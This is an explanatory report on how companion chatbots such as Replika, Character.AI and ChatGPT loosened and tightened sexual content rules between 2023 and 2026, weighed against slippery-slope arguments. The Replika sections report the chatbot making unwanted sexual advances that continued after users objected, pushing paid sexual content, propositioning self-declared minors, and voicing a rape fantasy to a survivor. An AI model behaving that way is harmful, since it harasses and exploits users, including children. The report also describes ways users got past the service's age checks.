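# Sexual and emotional content rules in companion chatbots: loosening, tightening and their effects, 2023 to 2026

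## Companion chatbots, their content rules and the slippery-slope argument

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or fictional character, and return to for the relationship. Two of the best known are Replika, which gives each user a personal companion, and Character.AI, where users create characters and talk to them. Some people use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT the same way. The companies behind these services have repeatedly allowed sexual or romantic conversation, withdrawn it after harm or protest, and sometimes restored part of it.

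Replika removed erotic roleplay (a text exchange in which user and chatbot act out a sexual scene) in 2023 and then partly restored it. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat (free conversation with its characters) in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenage suicides. OpenAI announced adult content for ChatGPT in October 2025 and shelved the plan in March 2026, while looser rules at Meta and xAI did reach users. Opponents of looser rules often warn that allowing some content will lead to allowing worse content. People who oppose the restrictions answer that refusal also does harm. Both claims are about what happens next, so events since 2023 can provide evidence on them.

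### What counts as a companion, and how many people use one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AI companions by their design, as systems built to engage users emotionally, often through an intimate social role. But how people use chatbots does not closely match how they were designed. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places ChatGPT and Replika at different points on a spectrum from assistance to companionship, and reviews research in which people's habits blur the distinction made in marketing. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants also increasingly run on the same software, which leaves relational purpose, and the settings that serve it, to distinguish a companion. A wide definition therefore best suits the history of content rules: a companion chatbot is one designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. A narrow definition would leave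 out ChatGPT, which has far more users than Character.AI.

Estimates of companion chatbot use depend heavily on how it is defined. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT, and about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. Only 4% used a chatbot for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey. Both uses were more common among younger adults. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support, compared with 1% and 2% of those 65 and over.

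Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The questionnaire counted ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used it as a companion; Futurism wrongly described the definition as excluding general chatbots. The examples shown to respondents, reproduced in Robb's *AI Companions Presentation*, included chatting about one's day or "anything on your mind", so a teenager who had done this once with ChatGPT could be counted in the 72%.

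Pew asked teenagers narrower questions and got much lower figures. According to Silberling (2026), *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 12% used AI for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. In the Common Sense survey, 13% were daily users, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. That figure is probably closer than 72% to what most people would mean by having an AI companion.

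Narrow survey questions can also undercount people who use chatbots for companionship. When *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) required chatbot users to choose one main reason for their use, 11.8% chose companionship, yet 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the chatbot in their own words. All the participants already used chatbots, so these percentages do not apply to the general public, but they do suggest that people come to use chatbots for companionship without having sought it. Company totals are no more reliable. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) cites over 30 million registered Replika users by August 2024, but many people register for an app and never return.

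### How a company changes what its chatbot will say

Loosening means changing the rules, model or filter to permit more sexual or romantic content, and tightening means changing them to permit less. Where a company makes the change affects how quickly it takes effect and how precisely it targets the intended content.

A written policy sets out which conversations the company permits, but it affects replies only when staff use it to judge the model's answers or to label examples for a filter. Training changes the language model, the program that produces the text. People or other models rate sample replies, and engineers adjust the model's numerical weights to make approved kinds of reply more likely. Training is slow, and its effects spread to other kinds of reply because the same weights produce the flirting, the consoling and the jokes. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the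 company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Rewriting it is much less work than training and can be done in an afternoon, but a persistent user can sometimes get round it.

Filters run outside the model. An input filter scores the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter scores the reply before the user sees it. When a score passes a threshold, the service blocks the text, substitutes a stock refusal or has the model try again. Moving the threshold requires no retraining, so filters suit a company that needs to change its content rules quickly.

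An output filter is a blunt tool because it can block affection along with sexual content. Suppose a user has spent months writing a story with a chatbot that plays her partner, a lighthouse keeper named Ivo. The filter blocks replies that score above 0.9 for sexual content, and after a scandal the company lowers the threshold to 0.3 (the numbers are invented). That evening she writes that work went badly. In the model's first candidate reply, Ivo pulls her close and kisses her forehead. She hadn't asked for sex, but the reply scores 0.4, so the service discards it and sends a blander one that offers sympathy and asks whether she would like to talk. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the transcript, so as polite, distant lines build up, later replies tend to be distant too, even when the filter would have allowed a warmer one. To her, Ivo has become a different person, which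 is roughly what Replika's users complained of in 2023.

Paywalls and age checks restrict who can use certain features without changing the chatbot's replies. A paywall reserves romantic or sexual features for subscribers. It keeps out some children, who have no bank card, and gives the company income that it would lose by tightening its content rules.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. With self-declaration, the user types a birth date, so anyone willing to lie can get past it. With age prediction, software estimates age from the user's behaviour, such as topics, vocabulary and hours of use. With verification, the user provides an identity document or a selfie. This is usually harder to get around, but users must give sensitive data to a service where they may be discussing sex.

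Every method of telling minors from adults lets some minors through and shuts out some adults. Suppose a service has a million accounts, a tenth of them belonging to minors, and its predictor catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It lets 10,000 minors through and shuts out 45,000 adults. A stricter setting lets fewer minors through but shuts out more adults.

### The slippery-slope argument

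In a slippery-slope argument, someone says that a step acceptable in itself should be refused because it makes later, unacceptable steps more likely. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, reports that scholars still disagree about how to define these arguments and how many types there are.

The legal literature is the most useful here because it deals with decisions by institutions. Frederick Schauer's 1985 article *Slippery Slopes* supplied the basic terms, which Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* (1992). The "instant case" is the step under consideration, and anyone making the argument concedes, at least implicitly, that this step is not wrong in itself. The "danger case" is a different, objectionable state of affairs that the step would make more likely. Someone who thinks erotic chat with a machine is wrong in itself is therefore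 not making a slippery-slope argument. Mayo adds that there must be intermediate cases between the instant case and the danger case, and that the danger must consist of later bad decisions. On this account, warning a drunk driver about accidents is sound advice but not a slippery-slope argument, because the danger is an accident and not a later decision.

Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), asks for less. His definition covers any decision A, however attractive, that makes it materially likelier that other people will later take a decision B to which one objects. He breaks the choice into three questions: how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead to B. Put as a rough inequality, and leaving other consequences aside, refusing A makes sense when

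[P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × harm of B > benefit of A.

The subtraction is easy to forget. If B would probably have arrived anyway, A bears little of the blame, however closely B followed it.

Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, describes a causal version of the argument: a proposal looks worth adopting, but it would plausibly cause a second state of affairs, which would cause a third, and so on until an outcome that should be avoided. Walton calls the forces that push events along "drivers". For example, a chatbot company might allow mild erotica, attract subscribers who want it, come to depend on their money, and then give way when they ask for something more extreme. Each step is a factual claim, and the argument is only as strong as the least supported of these claims.

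In the precedent version of the slippery-slope argument, the reason for one exception to a rule also supports a second, similar exception, then a third, until consistency leads the decision-maker to an intolerable result. *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an instalment of Volokh's article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes this as A resting on a justification J that would also justify B. If a company permits erotica because adults may decide for themselves what to read, the same reason seems to cover violent erotica, and perhaps detailed talk of suicide.

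This version of the argument is weaker when applied to companies than to courts, because a judge has to treat like cases alike, while a company can stop loosening its rules. The company may still face some pressure to continue, since users who have one permission may come to expect the next as a matter of fairness. Mayo makes a similar point about an employer who improves one worker's conditions, and concludes that there is no sharp line between the causal and logical forms of the argument.

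Walton's version of the slippery-slope argument requires that turning back be very hard. His full scheme includes a "gray zone" in which the agent loses control without being able to tell in advance where this will happen, as in his worked example of heroin. Without that element, he sees only an ordinary argument from bad consequences. Few loosenings could meet his standard, because a company can nearly always lower a filter's threshold again, although reversal can become expensive once users are attached and revenue depends on them. Volokh's definition has no such requirement, so a company that slides and later reverses course still counts as having slid. Many reversals would therefore count heavily against Walton's version of the argument and much less against Volokh's.

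Volokh's main contribution is his list of slippery-slope mechanisms, several of which apply to companies as well as legislatures. A first step can lower the cost of the next. Once a firm has paid for age checks and a payment system, further adult features cost little to add. A step can also change attitudes, since people tend to assume that an existing rule has a sound rationale. Finally, a middle position can be too hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of obscenity law, where the difficulty of applying the test helped bring the US Supreme Court within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception. A rule that permits romance but forbids explicit sex looks at least as hard to apply across millions of improvised conversations.

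There are still good reasons to be suspicious of slippery-slope arguments. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette argues that they sway people even when the details are vague or missing, and that there is always a better way to argue the same point. Volokh himself gave up on using historical case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether change A caused change B, a difficulty that also applies to every chatbot case.

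### Four predictions and their tests

Applied to companion chatbots, the argument leads to the predictions that loosening content rules will expose minors to sexual content, deepen emotional dependence, lead to worse sexual content, and weaken other safety rules. By Mayo's standard, only the last two are true slippery slopes, because they depend on later decisions by the company. Exposure of minors and emotional dependence are closer to the drunk driver's accident. They matter just as much, but the kind of evidence for them is different.

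For minors, a rise in sexual conversations on under-18 accounts after rules are loosened would support the slippery-slope prediction, as would evidence that children are reaching adult features. Working age checks and a flat rate of such conversations would count against it. If a child encounters sexual content on a service whose rules forbid it, that is evidence of poor enforcement but little evidence about the effects of loosening.

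Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support to the point that its absence causes distress or its use displaces human contact. Evidence would support the prediction if users who gain sexual features showed more of this distress or withdrawal than similar users who do not, and would count against it if the groups did not differ. Correlation alone is not enough, because lonely people may simply use companions more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds mixed results in the research on companions. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, others find less loneliness, and one finds no measurable effect on dependence or social health. *Frictionless Love* (2026) adds that researchers rarely separate types of companion, such as romantic partners and therapists, so most of this work cannot isolate the effect of romance, let alone sex.

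The prediction about worse content is about what the company will permit next. It is supported if a company that allowed consensual adult scenes later allows violent, coercive or child-related ones, and more strongly if documents show that the first decision made the second easier. It is weakened if the company keeps its limits unchanged for years or tightens them. Users tricking a filter into producing forbidden scenes does not settle the question, because they also do that under strict rules.

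To test whether relaxing sexual rules weakens other safety rules, one could compare how a company's chatbots handled self-harm, violence or delusion before and after the change. Stable or stricter handling would not fit the slippery-slope prediction. More harmful answers would fit it, but would not prove that relaxing the sexual rules was the cause, since a careless company may loosen all its rules at once.

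### What refusal costs

Volokh calls the opposing concern the "slippery slope inefficiency". Decision A may be beneficial, and many people may agree that it is, but fear that it will lead to B prevents it. With chatbots, this means that adults do not get something lawful that they wanted.

Part of that loss is autonomy. Adults read erotic novels without anyone's permission, and a private scene with a chatbot involves no other person. The usual reply is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to the user, and its maker benefits from keeping the user talking. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) gives this reply some support. It examined five popular companion apps and found erotic content alongside game-like rewards and substantial "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. These findings make a strong case for regulating the interface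 but a weaker one for refusing the content to an adult who has asked for it. Experiments can't measure how much autonomy is worth, but researchers can count the adults whom age checks shut out and the harmless conversations that filters block.

Tighter rules could also deprive users of emotional support. *My Boyfriend is AI* reviews studies in which even limited companionship from a chatbot reduced loneliness, and *Frictionless Love* cites others that found emotional reassurance and help during isolation. If users get this support from a character who is also a lover, banning sexual content may remove the comfort too, as in Ivo's case. Increased loneliness or distress that lasted for months after a tightening would support this concern, while evidence that most users settled down within weeks or turned to other people would weaken it. The loneliness studies concern companionship in general,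 so they cannot show how much of the benefit depends on sexual content. For most people, it may be very little, since enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing in a survey of 404 regular companion users that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces.

Restrictions can also cause displacement, in which users move from a service that tightens its rules to one that does not. The alternatives include small apps with few safeguards and models that people run on their own computers without a filter. If many users move, a restriction may improve the company's record while leaving its former users, including teenagers, less protected. Growth at laxer services soon after a restriction would be evidence of displacement, and the evidence would be stronger if researchers could trace users from one service to the other. If most of those who leave stop using companion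 chatbots, the restriction has achieved its purpose.

Tightening content rules can also start a slippery slope. Volokh, following Schauer, discusses cases where either choice might lead to bad consequences, and the mechanisms he lists work in either direction. A company that finds the line between romance and sex too expensive to enforce can ban both. Its filter may then also block a question about contraception or an account of an assault, because a blanket rule costs less to run than a careful one.

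## Replika removes erotic roleplay and partly restores it, 2016 to 2023

### From supportive friend to paid partner

Replika grew out of a memorial that the programmer Eugenia Kuyda made for a friend who had died suddenly. She fed his text messages into an algorithm that learned to answer in his style. Her company, Luka, built an app on the same idea and marketed it as an "AI companion who cares". Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) dates the launch to 2017, and Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* dates it to 2016.

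Most of the emotional dialogue came from scripts at first. By February 2023, a language model generated 80 to 90% of the conversation, according to Kuyda's remarks in The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. She traced the app's romantic use to about 2018, when Luka developed a text generator called CakeChat. The company considered limiting romantic conversations even then, but decided not to because users said these conversations helped with loneliness and sadness.

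Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, pieced together which models Replika used. Replika ran on OpenAI's GPT-2 from March 2020 and got early access to GPT-3 that June. Luka stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021, and by that August it was using an in-house GPT-2 trained further on user feedback. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's limits on sexual content may have been one reason for the switch. If the people who rate the most replies enjoy flirting, training on their ratings makes the model flirt more with everyone, including someone who came to talk about anxiety. Namvarpour and colleagues consider this a real risk for Replika because earlier research found that its main users were young men.

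Luka also charged $69.99 a year for a Pro subscription that unlocked a romantic partner with sexting and erotic roleplay. On free accounts, the chatbot remained a friend. Some users had chosen the "romantic partner" setting by January 2022, when *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) described how a few of them used it. For others, the sexual features were a large part of the appeal. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, two women said that sex with their chatbots was the best they had ever had.

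Artem Rodichev, Luka's former head of AI, who worked at Replika for seven years, told Reuters that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that the company put more emphasis on them once it saw that they could increase subscriptions. Kuyda, the chief executive, disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. Tong reported both accounts in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* in March 2023. By then Rodichev ran another chatbot company, so he was not a disinterested source.

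The advertising supports him, though. According to Vice (2023), Luka began running ads on Instagram and TikTok during 2022 that bluntly promoted sexting, lewd pictures, "NSFW" (not safe for work) content and "spicy selfies", often to people without a partner. Users saved copies of the ads. Namvarpour and colleagues date the introduction of erotic selfies to about September 2022 for female avatars and December for male ones, relying on an update log that users compiled. Kuyda told Tong that the "hot selfies" were a short-lived experiment with a brief ad campaign, and that most of the company's ads presented Replika as a helpful friend. She also said she didn't consider the images sexual because the avatars were not fully naked.

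If Rodichev is right, Replika went through the first stages of a commercial slippery slope. Luka tolerated romance because users liked it, then sold it, then advertised a more explicit version to find more buyers.

### The complaints of January 2023

Vice had reported on Replika's unwanted advances by 12 January 2023, when the blog We Hunted the Mammoth covered the report in *My AI companion is sexually harassing me, users complain* (2023). Replika's reviews in Apple's App Store were mostly positive, but dozens of one-star reviewers complained that the chatbot flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages they couldn't turn off. One reviewer, who claimed to be a minor, wrote that the chatbot had talked about touching them in "private areas". Users had complained of such advances for almost two years, but many of the reviews dated from January 2023. Futurism noted that the increase could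 coincide with the new advertising.

Vice's reporter also tried the app for about a month, using a free account with the relationship set to friends. The chatbot still flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic roleplay, so the sexual material also reached people who hadn't paid or asked for it.

Several of the people who complained did not want Luka to ban erotic roleplay. A rape survivor who went by "S" said her first Replika had told her it dreamed of raping her. She made a second, nonsexual Replika and worked on training the first to be kinder. She later had a gentle sexual roleplay with the first one that moved her deeply. She thought sexual content should be available, but not by default. L.C. Kent, who had deleted the app over its sexual advances, wanted people to opt in. A working opt-in setting would have met both their objections and been a much smaller change than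 the one Luka made a few weeks later.

### The Drexel study of harassment complaints

Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University tried to measure the problem using reviews on Google Play, the Android app store. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. After discarding very short and very long reviews, they used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105.

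Two people then labelled a sample of 500 reviews for complaints of sexual harassment, which the researchers defined as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that leaves a person feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated. Their labels matched almost perfectly. Labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, matched theirs well enough on the same sample that the researchers used it to label all 35,105 reviews. It flagged 1,040. People checked those and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

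The researchers sorted the 800 by what had happened. A review could fall under more than one heading.

| Context of the complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual approaches used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of the app's own controls | 85 | 10.6% |
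| Advances very early in the first conversations | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

In the 93 reviews about selling, the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange, sometimes with a blurred underwear picture, and the app then asked for payment to continue. One reviewer got such a picture by the seventh message. The 85 reviews about controls matter just as much, because these users had followed the app's instructions. They had downvoted replies, typed "stop" or chosen a nonromantic relationship, in one case "brother", but the advances continued. Kuyda later told Tong that customers had learned to reach "unfiltered conversations" for which Luka hadn't built the app. That may be true of some users, but it can't explain why the chatbot propositioned people who were trying to make it stop.

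In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors, one of them an elementary school pupil, and some reported that the chatbot carried on after they gave their age. The reviews are anonymous, so these ages can't be confirmed, but the Italian regulator found independently that the app did nothing when users declared they were underage.

Harassment complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Luka introduced the selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022. (The paper prints "December 2023", evidently by mistake, since its data end before then.) The peak came just before the press took up the story, so news coverage did not create it. Complaints fell significantly after Luka restricted sexual features in February 2023. This timing fits the view that looser rules caused unwanted advances and tighter rules reduced them. But if Luka also stopped its sexual advertising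 around then, that may explain part of the drop, since people who download a companion app after seeing an ad for "spicy selfies" differ from those who want help with anxiety.

It is hard to tell from these reviews how common the problem was. The 800 complaints are about 0.8% of the roughly 102,600 reviews left after filtering by length. That share could be too low, since nobody checked the reviews the model didn't flag, and most people who have a bad experience never write a review. It could also be too high, because unhappy users are more likely to post. The reviews also don't give the writer's age or sex, and the researchers set aside users who enjoyed the sexual content. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a separate analysis, classified 16.3% of the instances of harmful behaviour it identified in Replika as sexual misconduct, but this doesn't show how common sexual misconduct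 was across all conversations.

### February and March 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, drew on the authority's own checks and on press reports of tests on the app. Users gave a name, an email address and a gender to open an account, and Luka did not try to establish their age. Both main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms excluded only children under 13 and allowed older minors to join with a parent's permission.

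The authority also cited app store reviews complaining of sexually inappropriate content. It reasoned that an app designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people. Its legal objections concerned data. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how it used children's information, and a contract could not justify that use because minors in Italy cannot enter into such a contract. The order took effect at once and gave Luka 20 days to respond. Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023) reported the news the next day, and Luka blocked access from Italy. The order did not require Luka to change what the chatbot told adults in other countries.

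In early February, users everywhere found that their Replikas had begun to refuse sex because Luka had added filters without warning. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his chatbot in the app, got the stock reply "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." The Decoder found users on Replika's Reddit forum who said the filters sometimes also blocked non-erotic relationship talk. When a moderator told the community that erotic roleplay was ending, neither the moderator nor Luka gave a reason, according to Know Your Meme's *Replika AI shuts down erotic role play, community shares suicide prevention resources*. Vice reported that the Reddit forum's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines for distressed users.

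In an interview with Vice, which PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* dates to 17 February, Kuyda said that Luka had always meant Replika to be a friend. As generative models took over more of the dialogue, some users had begun romantic relationships, and the chatbot had taken those conversations further. She did not think Luka could yet make the experience both unfiltered and safe for everyone. She said Luka had been working on the filters since long before the Italian order. A month later she told Tong that neither the order nor investors had influenced the decision, and that the company wanted to stop at "PG-13 romance", roughly what an American film could show to teenagers. She also said that Luka had never promised any adult content, which is hard to accept because the company's ads had offered it.

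On 24 March, six days after the Reuters story about Butterworth and others, Kuyda announced a partial reversal on Facebook and Reddit. Anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version. She acknowledged that the change had been "incredibly hurtful" and said the only way to make up for it was to give those users their partners back as they had been. Newer users would not get the option, but Luka planned a separate app for them for romantic relationships, developed with psychologists and relationship experts.

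Kuyda said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched by the next day, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). The figure is limited evidence of demand, because it covers a single day and the eligible group included everyone with an older account, many of whom would never have used erotic roleplay. Butterworth switched at three in the morning and found his chatbot immediately sexual again.

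### Did Replika restore erotic roleplay?

Reuters reported that Replika had restored erotic roleplay. Business Insider first reported the same, but corrected its article on 30 March to say that Replika had not restored the feature and would not support erotic content. Kuyda had told Business Insider that Luka was bringing back only "version history", meaning the conversational models from January, for users who had joined before 1 February.

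The two accounts describe the same switch. The January models had engaged in erotic roleplay, so users who went back to them regained it, as Butterworth did within hours. A letter from Luka to the Italian authority, dated 31 March, the day after the correction, removes most of the remaining doubt. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, the company stated in the letter that it had restricted sexual and other adult conversations to users active on 1 February and made them unavailable to new users.

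Reuters was therefore right about what the app would do. Business Insider's correction accurately reported what the company said, but anyone who read only the correction would have been misled about the app itself. By "support", Kuyda may have meant that Luka would stop developing or promoting erotic features but leave an old version of the model available.

### Why Luka removed it

The Italian order is the most obvious explanation for the filters, which came within days of it. The Decoder pointed out that European data protection law could have extended the ruling to the rest of the EU, with fines in the tens of millions. Luka's letter of 31 March also listed the restriction on sexual content among the steps it had taken with reference to the order, which is hard to reconcile with Kuyda's statement that the two were unrelated. But Luka wanted the regulator to lift its block, so it had reason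 to present any recent change as compliance, and Kuyda, speaking to the press, had reason to present the restriction as a matter of principle.

The order may also not have been the only cause. Luka had already complied in Italy by shutting the service there, and a worldwide filter went well beyond what the authority had asked. Luka later chose 1 February, the day before the order, as its cut-off. That fits Kuyda's claim that the change was already under way, though the first of the month is also a convenient date.

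Press coverage and complaints are a second possible explanation. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* attributes the shutdown to users' outrage over unwanted advances, and a Washington Post story that Prasashan reposted also links the update to complaints that the chatbot was sexually aggressive. The complaints alone had not been enough, because Luka had received them for almost two years without removing anything. The difference in January was that journalists wrote about them. The influence of the press can't be fully separated from that of the regulator, since the Italian authority based its order partly on press tests and store reviews.

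There is little evidence that app stores pressured Luka. Vice noted that Apple is extremely strict about nudity and can expel developers, which explains why the selfies stopped at lingerie, but nobody has reported a warning from Apple or Google to Luka. If the stores had banned sexual chat, Luka probably could not have restored it for older accounts seven weeks later. Pressure from investors is about as speculative. Tong reported that venture capital firms often avoid anything close to pornography, but two of Replika's board members did not answer her questions about the change, and Kuyda denied that investors had influenced it.

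Kuyda said the reason was that Luka needed to set ethical standards. The company's earlier doubts about romantic use support her account somewhat. But Luka added erotic selfies for male avatars in December 2022, about two months before the filters, which is strong evidence against a long-standing plan to remove sexual content. More probably, the company sold sexual content willingly until press coverage made it a liability, and the Italian order then made waiting riskier. This is an inference, since Luka's internal documents aren't available, but it explains why the filters arrived so abruptly and why Luka could lift them for old customers once the protests became the bigger problem.

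### New users, the Italian fine and the rules since

For people who joined after 1 February 2023, the restriction stayed in place at least through the spring. Luka told the Italian authority on 8 May that it had put romantic content behind a paywall and disabled sexually explicit content for new users. It also described filters for self-harm, insults and murder that made the chatbot change the subject or offer self-help resources. In June it proposed tighter rules for Italy, with a free version and a paid one that would be romantic but not sexual. The payment card would be an extra age check. On 22 June the authority agreed to suspend its block if Luka met conditions that included an age gate and a waiting period before a rejected user could try another birth date.

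The business seems to have survived. Replika claimed 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023, and *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reported 500,000 that July. Both figures come from the company, which may not have counted the same way each time.

The Italian case ended in a €5 million fine, which the authority announced on 19 May 2025 in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). Luka had not replied to the formal charges in February 2024. The authority found that on 2 February 2023 the company had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way to check users' ages at registration or later. Luka had claimed that an age gate was in place before the order. The authority dropped one charge, about children's consent, on the ground that Luka did not offer the service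 to minors. The authority therefore fined Luka for data protection failures, including the failure to keep children out, and did not rule on whether a chatbot may have sexual conversations with adults.

The new age checks achieved little, according to the same decision. When the authority's technicians tested the app again, they found that a child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the real one in the profile and keep access. A rejected user could get round the 24-hour waiting period with a private browser window and a different email address. If users said they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18, and less direct signs of age had no effect. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model. According to the published text, an appeal was pending.

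It is less clear what new adult users may do now. In the introduction to a 2024 interview with Kuyda, reproduced by OODA Loop, the interviewer wrote that Replika had quickly reinstated erotic messages, and did not mention any restriction to older accounts. In Facebook's public ad library, Namvarpour and colleagues found that Replika was paying in summer 2024 for ads that promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies. In January 2025 technology ethics groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about deceptive marketing and emotional manipulation. The French magazine L'ADN reported the complaint in an article written no earlier than December 2025, and found that Replika's Reddit forum still had many reports of unsolicited sexual behaviour.

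Replika in 2026 is therefore officially for adults. Luka's last known rule for new accounts, stated in 2023, allowed paid romance but not explicit sex. Later ads and complaints suggest that the rule has loosened in practice or that Luka enforces it poorly, but they can't show which.

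## What the Replika removal did to its users

Luka's removal of erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023 was close to a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances at a known moment and researchers compare what happened before and after. The filters suit this method because they arrived without warning, affected users everywhere and set off a reaction that is still readable on Reddit. But because Luka changed the app for everyone at once, researchers had no unaffected group of Replika users for comparison.

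### The Replika forums before and after

For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected the archived posts from January and February 2023 in every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name. They divided these 12,793 posts, written by 3,784 users, at 3 February. Software labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral and identified its main emotion. The researchers also counted posts containing phrases from a mental-health word list, such as "PTSD" or "I feel alone".

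| Measure | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental-health phrases | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points on average and stayed high for the rest of February, except on the 25th. The researchers checked for a seasonal effect by making the same comparison for early 2022, when the negative share barely changed. It fell slightly after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. The rise is therefore hard to attribute to anything except the events of early February. But those events also included the news from Italy and Luka's failure to explain itself, so this method can't isolate the effect of the filters.

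Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. They judged that 65 were explicitly sad and that in 40 the user linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion. After the removal, the software found about 43 sad posts per day, so if the sample was typical, users wrote roughly 450 posts that month mourning a lost companion. Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people used the language of grief, not of customer complaints. However, 321 posts mentioned refunds, so people seem to have used both.

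The evidence on mental health is weaker. The increase is statistically clear, but it is based on 63 of 9,721 posts. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, and only 34 explicitly mentioned mental-health struggles.

A later version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, added posts about ChatGPT from around August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. It covered 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. The 25-point rise for Replika is more than double the 2024 estimate for the same event. Negative posts rose in both versions, and because the dates differ only slightly, most of the gap probably comes from the new version's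 use of a different model to label posts.

The published study also reports effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations. El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives them as 2.67 for sadness among Replika users and 1.41 among ChatGPT users. An effect size above 0.8 usually counts as large. But if the researchers compared daily totals, as they did in 2024, these figures measure how much the forum's mood changed from one day to another, not how badly any one person felt.

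Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse studied Reddit discussion of the removal in a 2024 article in the journal *Socius*. Their title quotes the complaint that "Replika removing erotic role-play is like Grand Theft Auto removing guns or cars". This complaint is about a product losing its main purpose, which is a different grievance from losing a partner. De Freitas and colleagues cite the article as evidence that the update also affected free users, who had never had erotic roleplay but noticed changes in their Replikas' personalities. They also group it with earlier work that they consider too anecdotal to show what caused users' distress. That criticism is fair, but a close reading of posts can still show how users understood the change.

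### Why a filter could feel like a death

The researchers attribute this to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They borrow the idea from psychological research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person after a change such as a degenerative brain disease. People give more weight to moral character and personality than to memories. A chatbot that remembers three years of conversation but no longer returns affection could therefore seem like a stranger, and users described their Replikas as "lobotomized".

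In a survey taken soon after the removal, users who felt more strongly that their Replika's identity had changed also reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* But they rated the change and their distress at the same time, during what De Freitas and colleagues call the most negative period in the history of the Replika forums. Users who were already miserable may therefore have judged the change more harshly.

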